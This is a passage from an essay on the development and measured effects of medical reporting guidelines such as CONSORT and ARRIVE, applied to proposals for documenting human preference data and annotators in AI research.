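*A history of the evolution of guidelines for reporting medical research* (Altman and Simera, 2015) traces CONSORT, the guideline for randomized trials, to a meeting whose participants had come to design a scale for rating trial quality. Early on, Tom Chalmers argued that poor reporting undermined any such assessment, so the group wrote a reporting checklist instead and called it SORT. It appeared in December 1994, the same month as a checklist from the Asilomar Working Group. Drummond Rennie, an editor at the medical journal *JAMA*, suggested combining the two, and members of both groups published CONSORT in 1996. They dropped SORT's rigid article format, which had failed in a pilot with an editor and authors, and let authors put the information anywhere in the paper.

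The first argument for such a list is that omissions mislead readers. *Helping editors, peer reviewers and authors improve the clarity, completeness and transparency* cites a review of 122 randomized trials of treatments for depression, only one of which gave any details of how patients were randomized. It also cites evidence that inadequate reporting of randomization is associated with a bias of about 20% in the estimated effect of a treatment. The omission doesn't cause the bias, but it keeps readers from telling which researchers randomized badly and which randomized well.

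Few items have evidence this direct. Moher and colleagues acknowledge that guideline groups more often include an item because experts agree it matters and papers frequently leave it out, so the choice of experts is important. Many groups use a Delphi survey, in which a panel answers a series of questionnaires, each revised based on the previous answers. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes the most recent one for CONSORT. In the first round, 317 people rated the proposed changes, and 290 were still taking part in the third. The panel included 198 statisticians and other methods specialists, 47 journal editors and 17 patient representatives, with some people counted in more than one role. Thirty invited experts then discussed the results for two days, and a smaller group wrote the final text.

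The checklist is too terse to be persuasive alone, so a long companion paper explains it. For each item, the paper gives an example of good reporting from a published trial, the reason for the item, and any evidence of bias or of frequent omission. Moher and colleagues also suggest piloting a draft, as the makers of an early guideline for meta-analyses did with two classes of students who were writing systematic reviews.

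Developing a reporting guideline takes time and money. In 2010, Moher and colleagues recommended budgeting about 75,000 Canadian dollars for the main meeting, plus at least 10,000 for preparation and 35,000 for a writing group. The 2025 revision of CONSORT appeared more than five years after its organizers met to plan it.

#### What changed between versions

CONSORT's makers revised it in 2001, 2010 and 2025, and the checklist grew from 22 items in 2001 to 30 in 2025. Some changes fixed problems that became clear only when people used the checklist. The 2001 version had a single item covering who could join a trial and where the trial took place. Journals often ask authors to give a page number for each item, so authors could give one for this item after reporting only half of it. Schulz and colleagues split the item in two. A preference-data item such as "describe recruitment and screening"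 would have the same flaw.

The 2025 version has seven new items, including ones on how the treatment was delivered in practice, how patients or the public helped with the research, and where readers can find the data. It also has an item on important changes made after the trial began and the reasons for them. That item would suit a project like Anthropic's, in which the guidance on what counted as harmful changed partway through.

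CONSORT's makers also leave out things they consider fundamental. The 2010 checklist omits ethics board approval because funders already enforced ethical review and journals usually covered it in their own instructions. This argument is weaker for preference data because, without an outside body that routinely checks vendors' ethical reviews, the paper may be the only place readers can learn about them.

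#### The flow diagram

CONSORT comes with a diagram that shows how many people the researchers assessed, assigned to each treatment, followed up and analyzed. Altman and Simera call the diagram the most widely adopted of CONSORT's recommendations, though published versions are often incomplete.

Suppose researchers assign 100 patients to a drug and 100 to a placebo. Thirty patients on the drug stop because of side effects, and the researchers leave them out of the analysis. Of the 70 who remain, 42 recover, which is 60%. Nobody leaves the placebo group, and 50 recover, so the drug appears to work. But if none of the 30 who stopped recovered, only 42 of the 100 patients assigned to the drug did, fewer than with the placebo. The diagram would show that the researchers assigned 100 patients to the drug but analyzed 70, and why.

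*Reporting of participant flow diagrams in published reports of randomized trials* points out that people excluded after assignment are unlikely to represent everyone in the study. The same can be true of excluded annotators, such as the more lenient ones in the study by Ghafouri and colleagues.

#### The register

CONSORT became a model for other guidelines, and in 2006 people involved in several of them started the EQUATOR Network, which officially launched in 2008. Its register helps authors find the right guideline, but being listed there doesn't guarantee that a guideline was developed using the recommended steps. Of the 262 guidelines that Schlussel and colleagues studied, 59% reported a consensus meeting and 29% reported a Delphi survey. For another 40%, it was unclear whether a Delphi survey had been done, so many guideline papers don't fully report their own methods.

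### Why ARRIVE has two lists

The original ARRIVE guidelines for animal research appeared in 2010. More than a thousand journals endorsed them, but authors still left out important information. Percie du Sert, Hurst and colleagues concluded in *The ARRIVE guidelines 2.0* (2020) that journals probably lacked the staff to enforce every item, and so divided the revised list in two.

| Set | Items |
|---|---|
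| Essential 10 | Study design, sample size, inclusion and exclusion, randomization, blinding, outcome measures, statistics, animals, procedures, results |
| Recommended Set (11 items) | Abstract, background, objectives, ethical approval, housing, care and monitoring, interpretation, generalizability, protocol registration, data access, conflicts of interest and funding |

Experts from 19 countries ranked the items, and researchers writing up animal studies then tried out the draft. Journals can start by checking the essential items and add others over time.

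The experts ranked items by how important they are for judging whether findings are reliable, which helps explain why ethical approval and animal care are only in the Recommended Set. A panel that used the same criterion for preference data would probably put exclusion rules in the essential set and hourly pay in the recommended one. Anyone who wants developers to report pay as a matter of fairness would have to argue for a second criterion before the ranking began.

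ARRIVE also requires authors to state when they had no exclusion criteria or excluded no animals. Without such a statement, a reader can't tell whether nothing was removed from a dataset or its creators forgot to report the removals.

### Templates for AI data

AI researchers have mostly written documentation templates. *Datasheets for Datasets*, which Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues first released in 2018, is a long list of questions about a dataset's purpose, creation and recommended uses. Bender and Friedman's *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (2018) focuses on language and people, including the annotators. *CrowdWorkSheets* covers annotation in the most detail, with questions such as how individual judgments relate to the released labels.

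The *Human Evaluation Datasheet* (2022), by Shimorina and Belz, is another template, designed for experiments in which people judge a system's output. Authors complete the Responsible NLP Checklist of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) when they submit a paper. Croissant RAI, the machine-readable format with a field for annotator demographics, stores the answers with the dataset, where software can search them.

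The closest thing to a template for RLHF is a list in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Casper, Davies and colleagues ask developers to disclose how they selected and trained annotators, how they chose the examples, what type of feedback they collected, how they checked its quality and consistency, and how the reward model dealt with disagreement. The list also covers the trained model and its risks. It is short enough to use, but each entry is only a phrase, so a vague answer such as "we selected annotators carefully" might be accepted.

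The table compares what the original versions ask about annotators.

| Template | Recruitment | Instructions | Pay | Demographics | Disagreement | How its makers developed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheets | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No | Own experience, trial datasheets, outside feedback |
| Data statements | No | No | No | Yes | No | Two authors' proposal with worked cases |
| CrowdWorkSheets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Review of research on annotation |
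| Human Evaluation Datasheet | Yes | Yes | Whether paid | Partly | Yes | Two authors, building on earlier reviews |
| ACL checklist | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Conference organizers, adapting earlier checklists |
| Croissant RAI | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Community working group |
| Casper and colleagues' list | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | Review of problems with RLHF |

CrowdWorkSheets is the only one that covers all five subjects, so a standard for preference data could take many of its questions from there. But its questions are meant for reflection as well as disclosure, and it doesn't rank them, so a developer with little time wouldn't know which to answer first. None of the seven was developed through a Delphi survey, although Datasheets for Datasets did test its questions on real datasets. The questions may still be sound, but nobody has asked a broad group of users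 which ones they could do without.

### A medical method for language models

*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, by Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, presents GUIDE-LLM, a checklist for studies that use a language model, for instance to label texts or to play the part of a participant. Ten researchers drafted 29 items and registered their plan in advance. In a first round in autumn 2025, 68 experts rated each item from "strongly exclude" to "strongly include". In the second, 80 experts voted on a revised list, and an item needed more than two-thirds of the votes to stay. The final checklist has 14 items, including the exact model version, the prompts and any human checks of the model's output.

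The first round took about five weeks, so the medical method needn't take years. Feuerriegel and colleagues acknowledge limitations in how they applied it, including uneven geographic representation and an overlap between authors and panel. They had offered co-authorship to experts who completed both rounds, which probably helped recruitment but also meant that panelists were judging a checklist they would co-author. The panel consisted of researchers, but a panel for preference data would also need annotators, vendors and developers who reuse other people's datasets, much as CONSORT's panel included patients.

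Several experts wanted a short list because they feared that authors would tick boxes without thinking. The vote produced one, but it left out potential bias in the model's output, comparisons with other models and the ethical implications of the study. These fell short of the threshold, and the online version offers them as optional items. The experts also saw no need for an item on ethics approval because they regarded it as standard practice, much as CONSORT's makers had in 2010.

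GUIDE-LLM can't serve as a standard for preference data. It covers whether people checked the model's output, but has no separate items on who those people were, how the researchers recruited them or what they earned. Feuerriegel and colleagues distinguish their checklist, which documents how researchers use a model in one study, from templates that document the model itself. Preference data need both kinds of record, one of how the judgments were collected and another for each study that trains or tests a model on them.

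### Where the comparison with trials breaks down

A clinical trial has patients, whose health the researchers study, and outcome assessors, who measure it. Annotators resemble patients when they give their own opinions and assessors when they apply a company's style rule. CONSORT has items for both roles, but an author has to know which ones apply, so the first item in a guideline for preference data should be about the annotators' role.

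Randomization also protects trials more fully than it protects preference data. If a trial's patients are unusually young, random assignment makes both groups unusually young, so the comparison between treatments is still fair, though it may not apply to older people. Randomizing the order of answers protects against annotators' habit of clicking on the left, but it can't remove their tastes, which the dataset is meant to record. Recruitment therefore affects the result itself as well as how widely it applies.

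The biggest difference is that a trial's researchers choose its main question in advance, while other developers reuse preference data for purposes its creators never considered. Suppose annotators choose the longer answer 70% of the time, regardless of quality. The original developer compares two models whose answers are equally long, so the preference for length doesn't affect the result, and an instruction to reward thoroughness seems too minor to report. A second developer uses the same annotators' judgments to train an automated judge, which learns the same preference. If the judge then evaluates a new model whose answers are longer in 90% of pairs, length alone would give that model a 66% win rate (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3).

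No list can cover every possible reuse of a preference dataset. Clinical trials pose a milder version of this problem because they come in many designs, so CONSORT has a core checklist and extensions for particular designs, such as trials that randomize whole hospitals instead of patients. Preference data could have a core list for data used to train general reward models, with extensions for red-teaming, expert tasks and datasets meant to represent a public.

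A trial report is also a finished article, whereas a preference dataset is a file that people copy, filter and merge. When a developer combines three datasets, the checklists in the original papers' appendices are easily lost. Facts that vary between judgments, such as the version of the instructions, the annotator's identifier and whether a person or a model made the choice, need to be in the file. Fields that describe the whole dataset, like Croissant RAI's, can be distributed with it. In this respect AI reporting is ahead of CONSORT, which was designed for articles.

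Guidelines for preference data have much less evidence to draw on than guidelines for clinical trials. By 2010, CONSORT's developers had collected more than 700 studies of how trials go wrong or how papers describe them. There are few experiments on preference data, and many of the most relevant ones involve hate speech, images or driving games. The developers of a first guideline would have to rely more on judgment and expect to drop items later. Moher and colleagues recommend occasional major revisions with clear version numbers rather than small yearly changes. This makes sense for preference data too, because papers that follow different lists are hard to compare.

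Medical guidelines also depend on institutions that can enforce them. A journal can require a completed checklist before it considers a paper, and many countries legally require researchers to register clinical trials. AI conferences can set similar requirements for the papers they accept, but a company can announce a model on its own website without an editor's approval.

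## Whether guidelines made medical papers more complete

A medical journal's support for a reporting guideline can range from mentioning it in the instructions for authors to paying somebody to check each paper against it. Researchers have compared several of these measures, sometimes by randomly assigning manuscripts to them. The cheap measures had little effect, and papers became clearly more complete mainly when somebody told the authors what was missing or when authors had detailed prompts as they wrote.

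Ten years after CONSORT first appeared, many reports of randomized trials still left out basic information. *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting* (Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues, 2016) cites a sample of 616 trials from December 2006. Of their reports, 47% did not define the main outcome, 66% did not say how the researchers had produced the random sequence, and 75% did not say how they had concealed the next assignment from the people enrolling patients. Concealment matters because a doctor who knows that the next patient will get the placebo may avoid enrolling a very sick patient.

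### Endorsement by journals

Some journals endorse a reporting guideline without mentioning it in their instructions for authors. Wang, Wolfram and Gilbert examined 559 biomedical journals in *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research by journals* (2024) and found that 410 mentioned at least one of five major guidelines in their instructions. Of the 47 journals listed as endorsers on the website of PRISMA, the guideline for systematic reviews, only 10 mentioned PRISMA there, compared with 73 of the 90 listed for CONSORT.

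The largest body of evidence on endorsement is a Cochrane review, which Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) summarize in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*. They counted a journal as endorsing CONSORT if it published a supportive editorial, mentioned CONSORT in its instructions or required a completed checklist. The review covers 50 evaluations of 16,604 trials. It mainly compares endorsing journals with others on 27 outcomes, most of them single checklist items. For each item, the relative risk is the share of trials in endorsing journals that reported it adequately, divided by the share in other journals.

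| Item | Relative risk | 99% confidence interval | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment of assignments | 1.81 | 1.25 to 2.61 | 2,396 |
| How the researchers chose the sample size | 1.61 | 1.13 to 2.29 | 1,843 |
| How they produced the random sequence | 1.59 | 1.38 to 1.84 | 2,231 |
| Background and rationale | 1.07 | 1.01 to 1.14 | 513 |
| Details of the treatments | 1.00 | 0.95 to 1.05 | 638 |
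| Who could take part | 0.95 | 0.56 to 1.62 | 683 |

Endorsing journals did better on 25 of the 27 outcomes. Five of these differences were statistically significant: the first four in the table and a total score across items. If 25% of trials in other journals described concealment, as in the 2006 sample, a relative risk of 1.81 would mean that about 45% did so in endorsing journals and more than half still did not.

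The last two rows matter most for preference data. A trial's description of its treatments corresponds most closely to the instructions given to annotators, and its rules on who could take part correspond most closely to recruitment. Neither was better in endorsing journals. The interval for participants is so wide that endorsement could have helped or harmed reporting considerably. The interval for treatments is very narrow, which suggests that most papers already described their treatments adequately. If the 638 trials were split evenly between the two kinds of journal, about 95% of them would need to have done so to produce an interval that narrow.

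Reports may not have needed much detail to pass, however. *Impact of an online writing aid tool for writing a randomized trial* (Barnes, Boutron and colleagues, 2015) cites evidence that more than 30% of trial reports described the treatment too vaguely for a doctor to repeat it. An item on annotators' instructions could fail in the same way if assessors accepted a description of the task instead of the instructions themselves.

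Turner and colleagues found no evaluation that had used random assignment. Journals that endorse CONSORT may also employ more statisticians or attract more careful authors, and reporting may have been improving anyway. Comparing the same journals before and after endorsement avoids some of these problems, but for 15 of the 27 outcomes, fewer than five evaluations had made this comparison. The count of 25 out of 27 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the outcomes come from the same trials. Three of the review's five authors disclose that they led CONSORT's development. They conclude only that endorsement "may benefit" the completeness of reporting, which remains inadequate.

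Evidence from physiology gives further reason to doubt that guidelines make papers more complete. The *Journal of Neurophysiology* tightened its instructions in 2016 and 2018 after an audit found poor statistical reporting. *Poor statistical reporting, inadequate data presentation and spin persist despite Journal awareness* reports a second audit, of 580 papers from 2019 and 2020, in which several practices were no better or had become worse. 40% of papers still did not define a threshold for statistical significance.

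### Requesting a checklist

Asking authors to fill in a checklist is a stronger measure, because they at least have to open the guideline. Hair, Macleod and colleagues tested this in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (2019). They randomly divided 1,689 animal research manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE* into two groups. Authors in one group received an email asking them to complete the ARRIVE checklist and give the page on which each item appeared. The other manuscripts went through the usual process. Nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts, and 31 of the 332 accepted papers in the checklist group had no completed checklist.

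Trained assessors then scored the 672 accepted papers without knowing which group each was in. (The abstract gives 762, but the two groups of 340 and 332 add to 672.) No paper in either group complied fully with ARRIVE. The median paper complied with 36.8% of the relevant subitems without the request and 39.5% with it. Of the 38 subitems, only the description of how the animals were kept improved significantly, rising from 52.1% to 74.1%. Reporting of excluded animals, the closest counterpart of excluded annotators, was 12.6% without the request and 14.5% with it. The request also added three days to the median time manuscripts spent in the editorial office.

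The request probably had some effect beyond the one subitem. Compliance was higher in the checklist group for 29 of the 38 subitems and lower for six, though most differences were a few percentage points. In an exploratory analysis, 41.5% of papers with the request stated whether the researchers had assigned animals at random, compared with 29.1% of papers without it. Hair and colleagues had planned the trial to detect much larger improvements, since smaller ones would not justify the extra work for authors.

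One reason for the weak effect is that a completed checklist can be wrong. In *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually*, Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018) looked at 12 randomly chosen trials from three journals that publish authors' checklists. Six trials needed a CONSORT extension that their authors had not used. For the other six, the researchers compared the checklist with the paper on six important items, and found only one paper fully consistent. In another, the authors claimed to have described allocation concealment, but the paper said only that somebody had picked a card "blindly" for each participant.

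Twelve papers are too few to estimate how common such errors are. The standard was also strict, since information counted as partly inconsistent if it wasn't in the place given in the checklist. Still, all twelve papers had passed through editors and reviewers who could have consulted the checklist.

#### Stricter checklists at the Nature journals

The Nature journals had better results. In May 2013, they began to require a checklist with life-science papers as part of a wider change in editorial policy. *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) compares papers from before and after the change with papers on similar topics in other journals. The main outcome was whether a paper on animal experiments covered all four of randomization, blinding, sample size and exclusions. Authors could meet a requirement by stating that they had not taken the precaution,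 for example that the people measuring the results knew which animals had been treated.

In the Nature journals, the number of papers covering all four items rose from 0 of 203 to 31 of 181, or 17%. (The abstract gives 16.4%, which doesn't match its counts.) In the other journals, 1 of 164 papers covered all four before and 1 of 189 did afterwards, so a general trend is unlikely to explain the rise. But 150 of the 181 later papers in the Nature journals left out at least one item.

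In *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research* (2017), Han, Olonisakin and colleagues compared *Nature* with *Cell*, which had no such checklist. They examined 20 papers from each journal in 2013 and 20 more from each in 2015. Reporting of randomization, blinding and sample size improved at least three times as much at *Nature*. Across both journals, the share of papers reporting the animals' sex also rose, from 47.5% to 77.5%, but the researchers attribute this to causes other than the checklist. Someone who had studied only *Nature* before and after the checklist might have credited it with that improvement too.

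It is unclear why checklists seem to have worked better at the Nature journals than at *PLOS ONE*. Completion rates can't be the main reason, because about nine in ten *PLOS ONE* authors in the checklist group also sent one in. The Nature checklist was shorter, with ten items on transparency. According to Han and colleagues, *Nature* also withheld peer review until it had the checklist and asked for an updated one with every revision. Authors have a strong motive to do what the editors of such a prestigious journal ask. Neither study of the Nature journals used random assignment, so other parts of the new policy may also have contributed.

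### Reminding peer reviewers

Peer reviewers already read each manuscript closely, so asking them to look for missing items adds almost no work for a journal. Speich, Mann and colleagues tested this in two randomized trials, described in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (2023). Reviewers of half the manuscripts received an email that listed and briefly explained ten important items that authors often report badly. They were asked to request any that were missing.

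The first trial covered reports of clinical trials at seven journals. In the 243 reports that were published, authors adequately reported 69.3% of the ten items when reviewers got the email and 66.6% when they didn't, a difference of 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.6 to 8.0). The second trial covered 178 trial protocols, the plans that researchers write before a trial, at one journal. The figures were 46.1% with the email and 45.6% without it, a difference of 0.5 points (−5.2 to 6.3). More than half the items in these protocols were not adequately reported, so a lack of omissions to fix can't explain the second result.

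Speich and colleagues suggest that unpaid reviewers may not want another task and may know no more about reporting guidelines than authors do. Some may have missed the email, which arrived separately from the journal's usual instructions. Authors may also have ignored reviewers' requests for the missing details. The trials measured only the published papers, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

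### Writing tools and templates

A finished manuscript is harder to change than a first draft, so several groups have tried to help authors earlier. Barnes and colleagues developed COBWEB, an online tool that turns each CONSORT item into a text box with a list of details to include and an example of good reporting. They gave 41 master's and doctoral students four hours to write the methods section of a trial report from a real protocol. Each student had the tool for three of the section's six parts, chosen at random.

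Assessors scored the text from 0 to 10 by looking for details that the researchers had listed in advance for each protocol. The average was 7.1 with the tool and 5.0 without it, a difference of 2.1 (1.5 to 2.7). Scores for describing the treatments rose from 5.3 to 7.1, and scores for describing the participants rose from 4.5 to 6.7. Endorsement had made no measurable difference on these two subjects, but authors can describe them better when a prompt spells out what a full description contains.

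The published reports of the same trials, from two leading journals, scored about as low as the texts students wrote without the tool. However, the assessors knew which texts came from the journals. The tool's prompts and the scoring came from the same guideline, which favors the tool. Nobody measured whether the fuller text was harder to read. The biggest uncertainty is whether researchers would use the tool outside a supervised session.

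Hopewell and colleagues tested a simpler tool, WebCONSORT, which combined the main checklist with any extensions a trial needed. When asking for revisions, 46 journals sent authors a link to it. Authors in the control group could only use it to make a flow diagram. In the 197 manuscripts analyzed, authors reported 51% of the most important items with the customized checklist and 47% without it, a difference of 4 points (−2 to 10). The researchers excluded another 127 manuscripts, mostly because they weren't reports of randomized trials, even though the journals had clear instructions to include only those. Nearly a quarter of authors chose the wrong extension or missed one they needed.

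Two later studies tested templates for the whole document. In *Enhancing reporting through structure* (2024), Blanco, Donadio and Cadellans-Arróniz compared trial protocols written by two successive classes of master's students in physiotherapy. Only the second class had a template with headings based on SPIRIT, the guideline for trial protocols. The average number of adequately reported items rose from 6.35 to 8.24 out of ten. After adjustment for language and whether the student was retaking the assignment, the increase was 1.79. Eight of the 17 protocols from the second class described possible harms properly, compared with none of the 17 from the first. Both classes had a three-hour session on the guideline, so teaching alone doesn't explain the gain, but the second class may have been stronger.

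Struthers, Harwood and colleagues ran the test closest to ordinary use, in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates* (2025). They randomly gave 130 researchers starting to write up a health study either a template or a recommendation of the right guideline. Only 41 returned a manuscript, and the analysis covers 37. On average, authors with the template fully reported 57% of items, compared with 50% for the others, a difference of 6.9 points (−4.6 to 18.4). The result is compatible with anything from slight harm to a benefit almost as large as COBWEB's.

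All participants in this trial knew that experts would check their manuscripts and send them feedback. This may have encouraged the control group to follow the guideline too, reducing the difference between the groups. The feedback may have been more useful than the template. Nineteen participants answered a follow-up survey. All 18 who had received the feedback before submitting to a journal said they had changed their manuscript in response, but nobody compared the versions to confirm this.

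Struthers and colleagues report that about half of published reporting guidelines have licenses that restrict reuse, which prevented them from making templates for some common types of study. Anyone writing a standard for preference data can avoid this problem by choosing an open license.

### Having an expert check each paper

The most demanding measure is to have someone who knows the guideline read each manuscript and tell the authors what to add. Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, using 24 trial reports at *BMJ Open*, which already required authors to submit a CONSORT checklist. For 12 reports chosen at random, a doctoral student with two years' experience of the subject used the authors' checklist to look for eight core items. The student then wrote specific requests, with examples of good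 reporting, and the editor sent them to the authors with the ordinary reviews.

Manuscripts that received the extra check finished with an average of 7.01 of eight items adequately reported, compared with 5.68 for the others. After adjustment for starting scores, the difference was 1.43 items (0.31 to 2.58). Six of the nine checked manuscripts that authors revised reached the maximum score, while only one of the nine unchecked manuscripts had the maximum, which it already had at the start. The checks did not delay the authors' revisions. They took an average of 87 minutes per manuscript, or about an hour for each additional item reported.

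The main result depends partly on invented scores. The journal rejected six manuscripts, three in each group, so they had no revised version to score. The researchers gave each one a final score of eight minus its starting score, reasoning that rejecting a badly reported paper is a success for the journal. A manuscript that began with two items therefore counted as if it had ended with six. The difference between the groups was larger (1.75 items) among the 18 revised manuscripts alone, so this choice did not create the effect. The effect disappears only if all three rejected papers in the control group would have reached a perfect score and the three in the other group would not have improved at all. A more serious limitation is that the trial involved one journal, one checker and very few papers.

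Other, less impressive evidence supports the same conclusion. An earlier randomized trial added a statistician's review based on reporting guidelines. Speich and colleagues count it as one of two trials showing a strong improvement. Blanco and colleagues, however, describe its effect as slightly positive and smaller than expected. They also cite a dental journal where reporting improved remarkably once editors helped with the checking.

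The journal *Trials* employs experts to review protocols against SPIRIT, and Wang, Wolfram and Gilbert found that 45% of its peer review reports mentioned SPIRIT. At *PLOS Medicine*, 6% mentioned CONSORT. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because *PLOS Medicine* publishes many papers to which CONSORT doesn't apply.

### Box-ticking

A common objection to checklists is that authors fill them in without improving the paper, and editors then assume that the paper is well reported. The inconsistent CONSORT checklists and the *PLOS ONE* trial both support this objection. A template carries a similar risk. Marušić (2015), commenting on COBWEB in *A tool to make reporting checklists work*, warns that such tools should not replace original thinking, though she sees them as a way to make sure that the necessary facts are in the paper.

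Authors may also write what they think the checklist requires instead of what they did, as CONSORT's makers feared. Most of these studies could not have detected this, because the assessors saw only the manuscripts. Adding "a computer generated the random sequence" raises a paper's score whether or not the statement is true. COBWEB is an exception, since assessors scored the students' text against the actual protocol. For preference data, a checker could use the released file to check at least some statements, such as the number of annotators or the share of items with more than one judgment.

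The best reply to the objection is to ask authors for something harder to fake than a tick. In their 2018 study, Blanco and colleagues propose asking authors for the section and paragraph where each item appears, and having them update these details before publication. They also recommend removing the words "if done" from CONSORT's item on blinding, since authors who had not blinded anyone might think they could skip it. A checklist for preference data could ask authors to copy the sentence that states how many annotators they removed and why, instead of asking a yes-or-no question about whether they described exclusions. An omission would then be obvious to the author as well as the editor.

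Authors sometimes tick the wrong box by mistake because the checklist items are vague. In the *PLOS ONE* trial, two trained assessors scored each paper on more than 100 questions. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.90 on whether the title named the species, but −0.03, slightly worse than chance, on whether the authors had specified the unit of analysis for at least one test. In the study by Struthers and colleagues, two experts on reporting guidelines needed an average of at least an hour per manuscript to settle their disagreements. Authors can't be expected to know whether a paper satisfies an item if experts can't agree on it. Anyone drafting a new checklist can find such items early by having two people independently score the same 20 papers.

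### Which measures the evidence favors

The table compares the randomized trials by the change in the share of items that authors reported. The comparison is rough because the trials covered different items and COBWEB's score is based on details within items.

| Measure | Manuscripts analyzed | Change in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requesting a checklist | 672 | 2.7 (difference in medians) | Not reported |
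| Reminding reviewers of trial reports | 243 | 2.7 | −2.6 to 8.0 |
| Reminding reviewers of protocols | 178 | 0.5 | −5.2 to 6.3 |
| Customized checklist at revision | 197 | 4 | −2 to 10 |
| Article template | 37 | 7 | −5 to 18 |
| Writing tool in a supervised session | 41 | 21 | 15 to 27 |
| Expert check with specific requests | 24 | 18 | 4 to 32 |

The firmest conclusion is that requests and reminders have at most a small effect on overall completeness when nobody follows them up. Four randomized trials with more than 1,200 manuscripts in total support this, and every reported confidence interval excludes a gain of much more than ten points. Endorsement is an even weaker intervention, so it probably did not cause all of the differences that Turner and colleagues found.

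Expert checking has the best support among the measures a journal could adopt now, but the true gain could be anywhere from trivial to very large. The improvement at the Nature journals makes a real effect more plausible, since it also followed a policy that authors could not easily ignore. Writing tools clearly help students in a supervised session. It is still unclear whether they help working researchers, and too many participants dropped out of the template trial to tell.

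These results favor a short checklist with a paid checker over a long one with no checker. At 87 minutes per paper, checking eight items in 300 papers would take 435 hours, which a large conference could afford more easily than a small workshop. None of these trials used a language model as the checker, which could be much cheaper. Blanco and colleagues advise journals to test any such change in their real editorial process before adopting it. A conference could run such a test in the first year by assigning a checker to a random half of its papers on human preference data and comparing the final versions of the two halves.

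## What AI papers and companies report today

In 2022, natural language processing (NLP) conferences began asking authors to complete the Responsible NLP Checklist, though Mei and colleagues note that reviewers rarely check the answers. Two audits from 2026 show what NLP papers report about the people who judge text, and most AI companies disclose much less about the people who do this work for them.

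### Two audits of research papers

Kunilovskaya and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of papers published at six NLP venues between 2018 and 2025 for 34 terms such as "human evaluation". They then used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract up to 26 facts about each of 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers. They counted tasks instead of papers because one paper may use students for one task and crowdworkers for another.

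To check the model, the researchers coded 72 tasks by hand and then settled their disagreements. The model matched the settled answers 79.9% of the time, about as often as two researchers had matched each other before settling their disagreements (79.2%). The model's chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.61 but was 0.38 on who the annotators were. The researchers' agreement with each other was only 0.19 on whether a paper described filtering the finished annotations.

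Mei and colleagues studied a narrower subject, the human evaluation of long texts such as summaries and dialogues. They coded 1,891 papers from 2023 to 2025, doing 284 from 2024 and 2025 by hand and using a model for the rest. They checked each paper for 20 details and counted a detail as reported even if the information was vague. They expected most studies to report 15 or 16 of the 20, but the median paper reported seven. Only five papers reported more than 13.

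The table compares the two audits, using the hand-coded papers for the second.

| Detail | Kunilovskaya and colleagues (tasks) | Mei and colleagues (papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of annotators | 90% (a broad group, such as students, is enough) | 35% (recruitment platform) |
| Number of annotators | 63% | 77% |
| Guidelines | 34% (enough to repeat the task) | 52% (any guidelines) |
| Pay | 56% (including 13% unpaid) | 29% |
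| Training | 19% | Not counted separately |
| Filtering of finished annotations | 25% | 6% |
| How disagreements were resolved | 24% | 30% |

The figures for recruitment differ mainly because the audits used different criteria. A paper that says "three students judged the answers" counts as reporting recruitment in the first audit but not in the second, which checked whether papers named the recruitment platform. The figures for pay reporting probably differ for several reasons. When authors did their own annotation, Kunilovskaya and colleagues counted this as reporting that the work was unpaid, and their search favored papers that mention annotation prominently. They also found that papers report less about annotators who evaluate a model than about those who help build a dataset, and Mei and colleagues looked only at evaluation. In the larger audit, papers state a specific amount of pay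 for just 28% of tasks.

Some of the higher figures are less impressive than they look. Kunilovskaya and colleagues report that papers described annotators' expertise for 86.5% of tasks, but this includes 1,061 tasks that the model classified as needing no special knowledge. Papers described expertise for 1,245 of the other 1,606 tasks, or 78%. Education counts as reported for 1,064 tasks (40%), but the model was told to mark it as reported whenever a paper called its annotators experts, which could account for up to 855 of those tasks. Papers reported annotators' language proficiency for 24.0% of tasks, gender for 6% and age for 5%.

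The hand-coded papers also often left out details that would take only a sentence to report. Just 14% stated who was eligible to take part, 11% mentioned an ethics review, and 28% showed the interface or its code. About 46% reported agreement between annotators, but only 17% gave the number of items used to calculate it. No paper used a power analysis, which estimates how many judgments a study needs to detect a difference of a given size.

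With 284 papers, a figure near 50% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. The standard errors in the paper's appendix are about 20 times too small for this purpose, apparently because they measure the noise from resampling rather than the uncertainty from the choice of papers. This doesn't affect the main finding, since a median of seven is far below 15.

The model-coded papers are weaker evidence. Mei and colleagues used the model's answers only for questions on which it was right more than 75% of the time, but that threshold is easy to pass when nearly every answer is "no". For example, the model was right 90% of the time on whether a paper reported filtering its data. Since only 6% of the hand-coded papers reported filtering, a program that always answered "no" would be right about 94% of the time. About a fifth of the papers chosen for hand coding also did not fit the study's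 criteria, so the larger set probably contains many such papers.

### Did the ACL checklist improve reporting?

Reporting was better after the checklist appeared than before it, though not on every subject.

| Detail in the larger audit | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | 20% | 40% |
| Specific amount of pay | 18% | 32% |
| Language proficiency | 18% | 26% |
| Training | 13% | 21% |
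| How disagreements were resolved | 23% | 24% |
| Annotators per item | 69% | 63% |

Reporting was already improving before the checklist, so these changes don't show that it worked. To account for this, Kunilovskaya and colleagues used an interrupted time series, which extends the earlier trend into later years and tests whether the actual results jump from that trend or follow a different slope.

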